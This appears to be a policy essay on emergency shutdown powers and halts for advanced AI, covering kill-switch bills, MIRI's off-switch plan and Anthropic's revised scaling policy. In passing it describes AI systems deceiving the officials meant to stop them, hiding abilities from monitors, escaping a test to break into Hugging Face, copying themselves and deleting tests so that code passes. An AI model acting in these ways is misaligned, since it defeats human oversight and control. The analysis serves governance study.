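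AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. An official who cut the power to stop an AI system might disable software that engineers needed to restore the power. Pendleton and colleagues recommend building in safeguards now, before changing course becomes "prohibitively costly". They point out that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

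A faulty software update from a cyber security firm gave the world a preview of such a loss in 2024. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports that the update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices. Nobody had chosen or prepared for that outage, so a planned shutdown with tested backups should do less harm, though leaders who remember the stranded passengers may not be very reassured.

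In some cases there may be no obvious moment to act. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which people rely on AI more each year, forget how to do the work themselves and weaken their oversight, until they have lost meaningful control. There is no emergency in any single year, so a trigger designed for sudden incidents would never operate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also takes gradual dependence seriously, but points out that delegating work to AI doesn't in itself cause a permanent loss of control. People may keep the right to decide and may have replacements for the systems they use. For example, a water company that runs its plant by hand one weekend a year would cope with an AI shutdown much more easily than one whose last experienced operator retired long ago.

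### Orders that arrive too late

Even a determined official may be unable to act in time. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials couldn't lawfully and swiftly cut the power to a rogue AI system. In their sequence of six steps, cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise measure and does the most harm. The developer first has to notice the problem. It can then disconnect the system voluntarily or shut down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can close the site, and network companies can cut its connections under government orders.

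The early steps work only if the right company is able and willing to take them. In the paper's main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, so it can't shut that version down. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one, so officials may have to search many small sites instead of a few large ones.

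Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved won't act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. They also say people might not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable AI system might cause several of these failures itself by deceiving the people responsible for stopping it. If four safeguards each failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. The risk would be much higher if one adversary could defeat them all.

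Colgan and colleagues think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Unclear law could therefore make officials too slow in moderate emergencies without restraining them much in the worst ones. A clear and limited power to order shutdowns could help with both problems.

### Agreeing when to act

RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The report found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts didn't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Tests before release might also miss the danger, because a model may behave differently when people use it.

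Many of their recommendations are about noticing and reporting problems. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say governments should track computing resources, consider making companies report risks and incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. They also say developers should write clear procedures for escalating a problem and rehearse them regularly.

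Developers should prepare "rapid and flexible" measures to contain an incident, while researchers look for better ones. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A government with an excellent shutdown system could therefore still act too late if it neglected detection.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis, because governments won't have time to negotiate from scratch once it begins. One of its examples is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials led the drafting of a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, years before governments reached agreement in 2016. Having the draft ready made agreement faster once there was enough political support,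 but it was not enough to make governments adopt the plan before then.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Preparation can also lapse before anyone needs it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

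In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause dangerous AI development with a weaker one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

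A pause by one developer could lower or raise the total risk, depending on how competitors respond. Suppose a careful developer creates 2 units of risk a year and its rival creates 5. If the careful developer pauses and the rival doesn't change, the total falls from 7 to 5. But if the rival takes over the careful developer's customers and researchers, and its own risk grows to 8 units, the total is higher than before the pause. A pause might also persuade the rival or a government to act, which would reduce the risk further. Anthropic says only that a lone pause could make the world less safe, and admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

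Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons for the change. Some of its models had come close to the levels in the policy, but it couldn't tell from its tests whether the models had passed them. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. The company also thought it might be impossible for one developer alone to achieve the safeguards for more powerful models.

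When the tests were unclear, Anthropic had introduced the safeguards as a precaution, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But it withdrew its promise to take the far more burdensome step of stopping. This behaviour fits the idea that people act on weaker evidence when acting is less burdensome.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have such arguments, it will delay until its own safety measures match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the company would be under the most pressure to continue.

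In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release models whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. However, he thinks it was more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. A participant in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but not that it depended on what other companies did. The participant calls the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

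In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It went slightly further in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its promises don't cover. Being free to pause is much weaker than being required to, but Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August, so dropping the pledge did not end its willingness to stop.

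Anthropic could stop its own training throughout, and only its commitment to do so changed. A company that sets its own conditions for a pause may rewrite them once a pause looks likely to be expensive, so a well-tested shutdown tool can become less likely to be used even if the equipment stays the same. This example is only one company's policy, and a law requiring a pause would be harder to change.

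### Would prepared people act well?

Colgan and colleagues show that American officials would struggle to act in time, and Somani and colleagues show that nobody had agreed on when to act. Neither group observed a prepared official deciding whether to act on a warning. Unprepared people do not always hesitate, either. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without a tool designed for that, and countries without emergency rules in their constitutions declared more emergencies than countries with them.

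Suppose officials receive 100 alarms, of which ten are real. The table compares unprepared officials with two prepared groups.

| | Real emergencies stopped, out of 10 | Needless shutdowns, out of 90 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 2 | 0 |
| Prepared, with good judgement | 9 | 9 |
| Prepared, with poor judgement | 9 | 80 |

The unprepared officials missed eight real emergencies, which is a good reason to prepare. But their record isn't enough to predict which of the other two groups they would resemble once prepared. Preparation removes the obstacles that stopped them from acting, and some of those obstacles had also prevented needless shutdowns.

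Gruetzemacher wants leaders to authorise drastic measures "when necessary". They would have to recognise when that is, but he leaves detection and verification outside the scope of his paper. He also wants the response to work even if detection and verification work poorly. Such a response would be useful in a real emergency, but it would be just as effective if leaders ordered a shutdown by mistake.

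Poor judgement may still be better than inaction if shutdowns do little harm. If each shutdown does 20 units of harm and each real emergency stopped saves 800, the officials with good judgement produce a net benefit of 6,840 and those with poor judgement 5,420. If dependence on AI raises the harm from each shutdown to 100, good judgement still produces a net benefit of 5,400, but poor judgement produces a net loss of 1,700. Officials with poor judgement therefore do more good than harm only while society can manage without the systems they switch off.

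## Would a prepared halt to AI development become permanent?

Shutting down an AI model that people already use, such as Fable 5, creates pressure to restore it. A halt to frontier development would stop companies from building the next generation of models but could leave today's models running. Much of the loss would be medicines and products that were never developed, and people seldom campaign for something they never had. AI companies would push to end the halt, but a long one would probably weaken them. A halt could therefore last much longer than a shutdown, and perhaps longer than its supporters intended.

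### An off switch first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has the most detailed plan for a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, argue that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity unless the world stops developing it until it is safe. They accept that too few governments agree, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Governments would first build the off switch, including ways to find and monitor AI chips, laws that allow a shutdown, and a clear chain of command. People who think a halt is unnecessary might still support this, because the same monitoring would help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

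If governments used the switch, they might first contain an emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped from its developer. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium lasting "years, decades, or centuries". Governments could lift the moratorium once they had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, but Barnett and Scher say researchers don't yet have even a theoretical plan for reaching that point.

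The team later drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for many near-frontier models of 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of advanced chips outside a monitored site, and some AI research would become illegal. The treaty would have no end date, but a country could leave with 12 months' notice.

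MIRI's staff say that the switch and the halt are separate. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Governments would still need the political will to use it. But MIRI's *Summary* of the plan, published in April 2026, expresses the hope that humanity will build the switch and "then likely" use it for a long halt. It recommends starting with the switch if a halt isn't politically feasible yet. A government that opposes a halt could reasonably suspect that MIRI is asking it to take the first step towards one.

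That suspicion isn't a reason to reject the switch, because its designers won't decide when to use it. A council can buy land along the route of a proposed motorway and still vote against the motorway. Preparing a switch is harder to separate from restricting AI on a technical level. Barnett and Scher ask how widely AI could spread before an off switch stopped working, and how governments might block the release of models that would spread it that far. They also ask whether governments could delay autonomous systems that a switch couldn't control. These are research questions, not proposals, but they show that a government might have to restrict some AI just to keep its switch working. It could require a separate vote on a halt, but it probably couldn't build a lasting switch without restricting AI development at all.

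### Why governments might keep extending a halt

Opponents of a long halt argue that governments would extend even a temporary one by default. Their usual example is German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government suspended its oldest reactors for three months. Those reactors never restarted, and Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023.

An AI halt might be even harder to end because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. A system that hid its intentions could pass every test its developer devised. If governments demanded proof before lifting the halt, they might wait for decades. Chips and ideas would accumulate in the meantime, so lifting the halt could cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Fear of that leap would be a reason to extend the halt, and each extension would make the leap larger. This lock-in would grow even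 while officials did nothing, unlike the kind that might come from repeated drills. People who feared losing their jobs to AI might also defend the halt after the original danger had passed.

The German example is weaker evidence than it seems that a temporary halt becomes permanent. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. After the accident, parliament voted by a large majority for a new phase-out. The three-month suspension may have made the decision easier, but many Germans had wanted a phase-out for years.

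Some moratoriums in other fields have ended. Biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause three years later when it had a new review procedure. In both cases the authorities had to write rules for doing the work, which is much easier than proving that the work can never cause a disaster. But restrictions on human cloning have lasted for decades. A handful of cases can't show how long an AI halt would last, but they suggest that it would be easier to end if governments set a condition that somebody could meet.

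### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. Safe superintelligence would stop ageing from killing people, and someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old could expect to live about 1,400 years.

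Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and let x be the probability that it kills everyone. Launching it gives people a longer life on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result is an argument against a permanent halt but not a temporary one, because it assumes that people who don't launch now will never have another chance.

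Once Bostrom allows for waiting, the best time to go ahead depends on how quickly researchers reduce the risk. In the simplest version of his model, a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about nine years, while a 20 per cent risk that falls at the same rate justifies only eight months. In both cases, developers would go ahead while the chance of killing everyone was still almost 19 per cent. In more elaborate versions, he often recommends that developers pause for months or a few years between building a system capable of human-level work and releasing it widely, because they can learn most by studying the real system.

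These conclusions depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, so he doesn't count the loss of future generations as part of the harm of extinction. Someone who cares about those generations would accept a much longer wait. He also assumes an enormous gain in lifespan. He acknowledges that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

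His account of how pauses could go wrong doesn't depend on those assumptions. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or into the military if the rules exempted national security. Enforcement might require a system of control that pushed governments towards totalitarianism. A brief moratorium might also become what he calls a "de facto permaban". He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes are.

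Bostrom explains how a permanent ban could come about without anyone choosing it. A swimmer who intends to get into cold water may keep deciding to wait another minute. Governments could keep postponing the launch of superintelligence in the same way, because the danger would be immediate and most of the benefits would come later. Each new group of leaders could rationally delay for its own good reasons if the people in charge were always healthy enough to wait a few more decades.

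Competition would normally keep a halt from becoming permanent. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause loses its purpose once a rival catches up. OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 ended within weeks. A national moratorium can last longer, and a worldwide one longer still, because companies could not move their work elsewhere. MIRI's plan depends on closing off every such alternative. A more effective halt would therefore face less pressure from competitors to end.

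### When to stop waiting

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, is more supportive of restraint. He supports "building the brakes", or giving humanity the ability to slow AI down if stronger evidence of danger appears. He thinks this would probably lead to a delay of several years in an ideal world.

Carlsmith compares the benefit of waiting with the risks people face in the meantime. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, well below the 2.5 per cent implied by Bostrom's 40 years. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins civilisation. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects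 researchers to manage that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

These figures also show why governments that agree on every fact might still disagree about when to end a halt. Suppose the danger from AI has fallen to 3 per cent, and one more year of research would reduce it to 2.8 per cent. A government that cares mainly about people now alive would end the halt, because a gain of 0.2 points is less than their 0.75 per cent risk of dying. One that cares mainly about the survival of civilisation would continue it, because 0.2 points is more than 0.1. If the halt could end only when both governments agreed, it would continue.

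Carlsmith thinks that supporters of a halt sometimes set too high a standard for ending it, such as a formal proof of safety. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement from late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Either condition could be met long before the other. Neither accounts for the danger of waiting, which could increase in the meantime.

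### Why a halt might collapse instead

A halt might also end too early. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States soon followed. The three countries didn't agree to a lasting ban on atmospheric tests until 1963.

Carlsmith doubts that governments could maintain an AI halt for decades. A new president might leave the agreement, and countries can hide research on training methods much more easily than they can hide a data centre. He cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a country with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Methods would probably improve more slowly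 during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that can do research might speed up progress again.

Scher and colleagues are also pessimistic about partial halts. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They therefore want worldwide enforcement. That would protect the halt from collapse but, if Bostrom is right, make it more likely to last too long.

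Carlsmith describes another problem that could lead to either outcome. Inspectors can count a country's chips without learning how its AI works, but to decide whether a new model is safe enough to build, they would need to know a great deal about it. American officials would worry that Chinese inspectors were passing these secrets to their own government, and Chinese officials would worry about American inspectors too. Two rivals might therefore be able to verify a halt without finding an acceptable way to let anyone resume development. The halt would then continue until one of them grew tired of waiting and withdrew.

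### Which mistake is easier to undo?

Supporters of a halt can reply that when nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be, it makes sense to risk halting unnecessarily, because people can restart AI development but can't come back from extinction.

The fact that a halt can be reversed is a good argument for a short one, but a weaker argument for a long one, because the value of being able to restart depends on whether people would do so. A halt also has effects that nobody can reverse. About 60 million people die each year, and better AI might have led to treatments that saved some of them. Even so, people could still end a halt after a century, whereas extinction would leave nobody to change course. The comparison would be closer if enforcing the halt produced a worldwide dictatorship strong enough to prevent anyone from ending it.

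Some people would want a halt to be permanent, so that humanity never builds AI above a certain level. Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom says they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. Members of a coalition might therefore agree to start a halt without having agreed on whether it should end.

### What an expiry date changes

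The length of a halt may depend less on how many people support it than on what happens without agreement. Suppose governments have a 20 per cent chance each year of forming a coalition strong enough to change the status quo.

If governments are divided enough that a coalition to end or renew a halt has only a 20 per cent chance of forming each year, an open-ended halt lasts five years on average (1 / 0.2), because it continues until a coalition forms to end it. A halt that expires every year unless governments renew it lasts 1.25 years on average (1 / 0.8), because it has an 80 per cent chance of ending each year for lack of a coalition to renew it.

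| | Open-ended halt | Halt that expires yearly unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 5 years | 1.25 years |
| Chance of lasting at least 3 years | 64% | 4% |
| Chance of lasting more than 10 years | 11% | About 1 in 10 million |

The expiry date almost eliminates the danger of a halt that drags on through inertia. But if researchers needed three years to make AI safe, a halt that needed renewal every year would almost certainly end too soon. A longer term helps, but it can also be too long. A halt that ran for five years at a time, with the same 20 per cent chance of renewal and no way to end it early, would last 6.25 years on average, longer than the open-ended halt.

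An expiry date does little to end a halt if governments keep wanting to renew it. If public fear of AI made the chance of renewal 90 per cent each year, a halt that had to be renewed yearly would last ten years on average. That would resemble the German case, in which a majority voted for the result. Opponents might still think the halt a bad policy, but they couldn't blame the default for keeping it in place.

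Treaties offer little guidance on writing conditions for ending a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None named specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, though most had rules for a country that wanted to leave. Under international law, countries can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, but they may have no other way out if it says nothing about termination or withdrawal. If a halt depended on such a treaty with many members, the yearly chance of ending it could be far below 20 per cent.

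A right to leave makes a halt easier to end. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that members could leave with 12 months' notice. If either the United States or China withdrew, the halt would probably collapse once that period had passed. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large AI data centre so far. A shorter notice period makes the halt more fragile, but with a longer one, a country outside the agreement might overtake its members before they were free to respond.

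Governments could instead agree to vote on renewal after a fixed period. Everyone would know when the halt was due to end, but this would also help developers stockpile what they needed and lobbyists time their pressure. A council of experts might match the length of the halt to the danger better than a fixed date would, but governments might not accept its judgement. The council's voting rule would also strongly affect the chance of ending the halt. If each of ten experts independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving an end, the chance of approval would be about 11 per cent under a unanimity rule and 97 per cent under a majority rule.

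Finke recommends combining these ideas. Governments would agree to a halt of fixed length and set up a new organisation at the start, which would specify the conditions for safe development at the end. Members could leave early in extraordinary circumstances. He also expects governments to raise the limit on computing power in steps instead of removing it all at once. This would reduce the sudden leap in AI that might otherwise make them afraid to end the halt. Governments would still have to find conditions that experts can check, and Finke says how best to do so remains an open problem.

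### The inspectors could outlast the halt

The organisations that enforce a halt might survive long after it ended. For example, companies could resume training in the fifth year while inspectors continued to visit data centres for another fifty. The off switch requires this to some extent, since governments need the ability to stop AI before a halt begins and must keep it after the halt ends. Carlsmith also prefers permanent checks to one long pause followed by unrestricted development. Under these checks, developers would need approval for each new level of AI.

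The danger is that a government could use these powers for other purposes. Barnett and Scher write that central control over computing power "poses a major risk of authoritarian control". They rate the risk of a harmful lock-in under their own plan as medium, lower than under an American national project to build superintelligence first and the same as under the other two scenarios they consider. MIRI argues that the risk would be fairly low if countries built the switch together, but neither this estimate nor Barnett and Scher's ratings are based on measurements.

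Enforcement would probably become more intrusive the longer the halt lasted. If training methods kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations at the start would need only 10²² after about four and a half years, which is the level at which monitoring begins in the draft treaty. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits, and might eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Restrictions on research could slow the improvement, but inspectors would then have to find out what scientists were working on. Carlsmith finds that surveillance much more frightening than the control of chips. He mentions dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an end date.

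These organisations could also prolong the halt. Governments would ask the inspectors whether it was safe to resume development, but the inspectors, like a shutdown agency's staff, might lose their jobs if the answer was yes. Finke warns that somebody might spend heavily to preserve an agreement even after safe development had become possible. Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by having one body enforce the halt and another judge when to end it.

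The halt on training and the inspectors' mandate need different expiry dates. If inspections ended as soon as companies resumed training, governments would have no off switch when they were most likely to need one. If inspections had no end date, the inspectors' powers could become permanent even though the halt did not. A mandate that lapsed a few years after training resumed, unless governments renewed it, would give them time to see whether the new systems were safe.

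## Which rules keep a ready tool from being used too readily?

Some rules apply before officials use an emergency tool, such as a requirement for strong evidence or a second official's signature. These rules delay every use, including the justified ones. Other rules, such as an expiry date or a review, take effect only after the tool has been used. They let officials act at once and limit how long a mistake can last, although officials who expect a hostile review may hesitate.

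### Build first, decide later

In February 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected perhaps 200 others. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole population, and Congress soon provided $135 million. Vaccinations began in October. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, but the epidemic had not arrived. Officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

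The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to study what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised officials for deciding more in March than they needed to. Manufacturers had to start work in the spring to have vaccine ready by the autumn, but officials could have decided later whether to inject it. Because they treated the two as a single decision, they had no set time to reconsider when the summer passed without another outbreak.

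Some experts had suggested storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Supporters of mass vaccination answered that influenza could spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. The strength of that objection depends on how much protection a late start would lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that making the vaccine costs 20 units, injecting it costs 60, and an epidemic has a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If early vaccination would prevent 1,000 units of damage, committing to both steps in March yields an average net gain of 20 (0.1 × 1,000 − 80). If officials make the vaccine but inject it only when an epidemic appears, and the late campaign still prevents 600 units, the average net gain is 34 (0.1 × 540 − 20). With these figures, storing the vaccine is the better policy if a late campaign would prevent more than 460 units of damage.

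A ready AI shutdown takes minutes or hours instead of months, so officials usually lose much less by waiting for evidence before deciding. The exception is a system that could copy itself elsewhere while they wait. Neustadt later urged planners to ask what new information would change their minds, a question he credited to Russell Alexander, one of the government's vaccine advisers. A shutdown agency could answer it in advance by listing which findings would lead it to use its tool and which would lead it to stop.

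### What lawmakers have proposed

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, sets separate rules for building a shutdown tool and for using it. Large developers would always have to be able to shut down their systems, but the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers.

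Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill in July with Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it fails, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will chair the House Democrats' caucus. Democrats will control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the party will do about AI and that states may move faster.

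Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States and let companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's request to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). No vote appears to have followed.

In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave two agencies until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep checking. The order did not create a shutdown power, and only the legislature can create the one that the agencies' report recommended.

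| | Who could give the order | What would permit it | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Blocked in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Before the House, with changes planned |
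| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | No bill yet |

The British government rejected a similar power, saying it wouldn't work. That objection is weaker against narrow orders, since a British data centre can disconnect one of its own machines whatever happens in other countries. Without the power, ministers can't overuse it, but in an emergency they might use a law meant for something else, as American officials did in June.

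### What counts as an emergency?

The House bill defines a covered incident in four ways:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
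4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the clause on deaths and damage requires harm. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, but the definition isn't limited to these examples. An AI agent that has to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests, and one that has to keep customers happy may offer refunds that nobody authorised. Both are arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended, so a secretary who wanted to act against a large developer could probably find a covered incident in its records.

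The trigger may also be too narrow. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to outsiders, so it might not apply to an unreleased model anyway. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists the break-in among the problems the bill is meant to address.

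A precise trigger adds little delay if officials can observe it directly, such as a model running on a computer it was not meant to reach. A trigger that depends on intentions takes longer, because officials must establish what the developer wanted and what the system was trying to do. Officials may also hear of the incident late, and faster reporting could save more time than any change to the order itself. Under the House bill, companies would have 15 days to report an incident, far longer than a dangerous agent would need to spread. California's advisers would shorten the state's 15-day limit to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

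The House bill sets no standard of proof; the secretary only has to "determine" that an incident has occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's advisers would require compelling evidence. But a high standard can also block justified uses. In the earlier worked example, using a prepared tool in response to an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being real gained 220 units on average. A law that required officials to think the danger more likely than not would have forbidden that use.

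California's wording might not have that effect, because officials could have compelling evidence of a risk that is only moderately likely. For example, three independent tests might all show that a model has a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Whether that was enough would depend on how a court interpreted "serious risk". A better law might require more evidence for more harmful measures, so that officials would need little to suspend one account for an hour but a great deal to withdraw a model that hospitals use. Collecting more evidence would then delay only the most harmful measures.

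Another proposal in Congress has a similar gap. In November three representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would allow emergency action against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on an industry blog, objects that this phrase and California's "emergency" require judgement and don't specify what evidence would be enough. Legislators can't foresee every kind of incident, so they may need some general wording. But they could add examples that officials had rehearsed, which would save time in the cases legislators had foreseen.

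### How much to switch off

Under the House bill, an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the clause doesn't mention the harm the order would do. The secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for issuing an order. California's advisers would instead require the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.

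These two tests can give different answers. Suppose a model that runs the payroll for thousands of businesses has been hiding its actions from its monitors. A complete shutdown might be proportionate to such serious behavior. But if the model can do damage only by running code, disabling that function would be enough, and officials in California would have to choose that instead.

Looking for the mildest sufficient measure takes time. Suppose a full shutdown does 20 units of harm, while disabling one function does 2 and has a 70 per cent chance of working. Officials need an hour to find out whether it has worked, and they shut the model down if it hasn't. Trying the milder measure first does 8 units of harm on average (2 + 0.3 × 20), plus any damage the system does in that hour if the measure fails. An immediate shutdown is better only if the system would do more than 40 units of damage in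 that hour. When officials fear that much damage, they could shut the whole model down and restore each function once they know it is safe. They would then meet the duty to find a milder measure without delaying the shutdown.

Officials can choose a milder measure only if the company has built it. The bill requires the ability to stop the model answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary must only *consider* requiring most of the milder measures, including throttling, disabling one capability and moving customers to a backup. A secretary who required none of these would have few options between suspending accounts and stopping the whole model. The bill therefore doesn't guarantee the graduated response its sponsors describe, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, although Anadolu Agency describes the milder measures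 as requirements.

The bill's clause on accounts would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law, or even the product's terms of service. An emergency order may include such a suspension. A user uninvolved in the incident could reasonably call the suspension disproportionate, but the bill gives users no way to appeal.

### Who decides, and what if nobody does?

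The homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent. Requiring consent would prevent some mistakes and cause others. Suppose each official wrongly orders a shutdown in 10 per cent of false alarms and wrongly refuses one in 10 per cent of real emergencies. If two of them have to agree, and judge independently, they order needless shutdowns in only 1 per cent of false alarms but fail to act in 19 per cent of real emergencies. Finding the second official also takes time, and if both rely on the same faulty report, requiring the second official's consent adds almost no protection.

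California's advisers would make the developer responsible for acting first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused to contain a serious danger. Officials would not have to order shutdowns that the company would have carried out anyway, and the company usually knows which measure would do least harm. But the state might lose hours while the company insists that the danger is under control. A short deadline for the company's response would limit the delay. Kennedy's bill does not provide for the government to step in, so a developer that undervalued the harm to other people could leave its shutdown switch unused.

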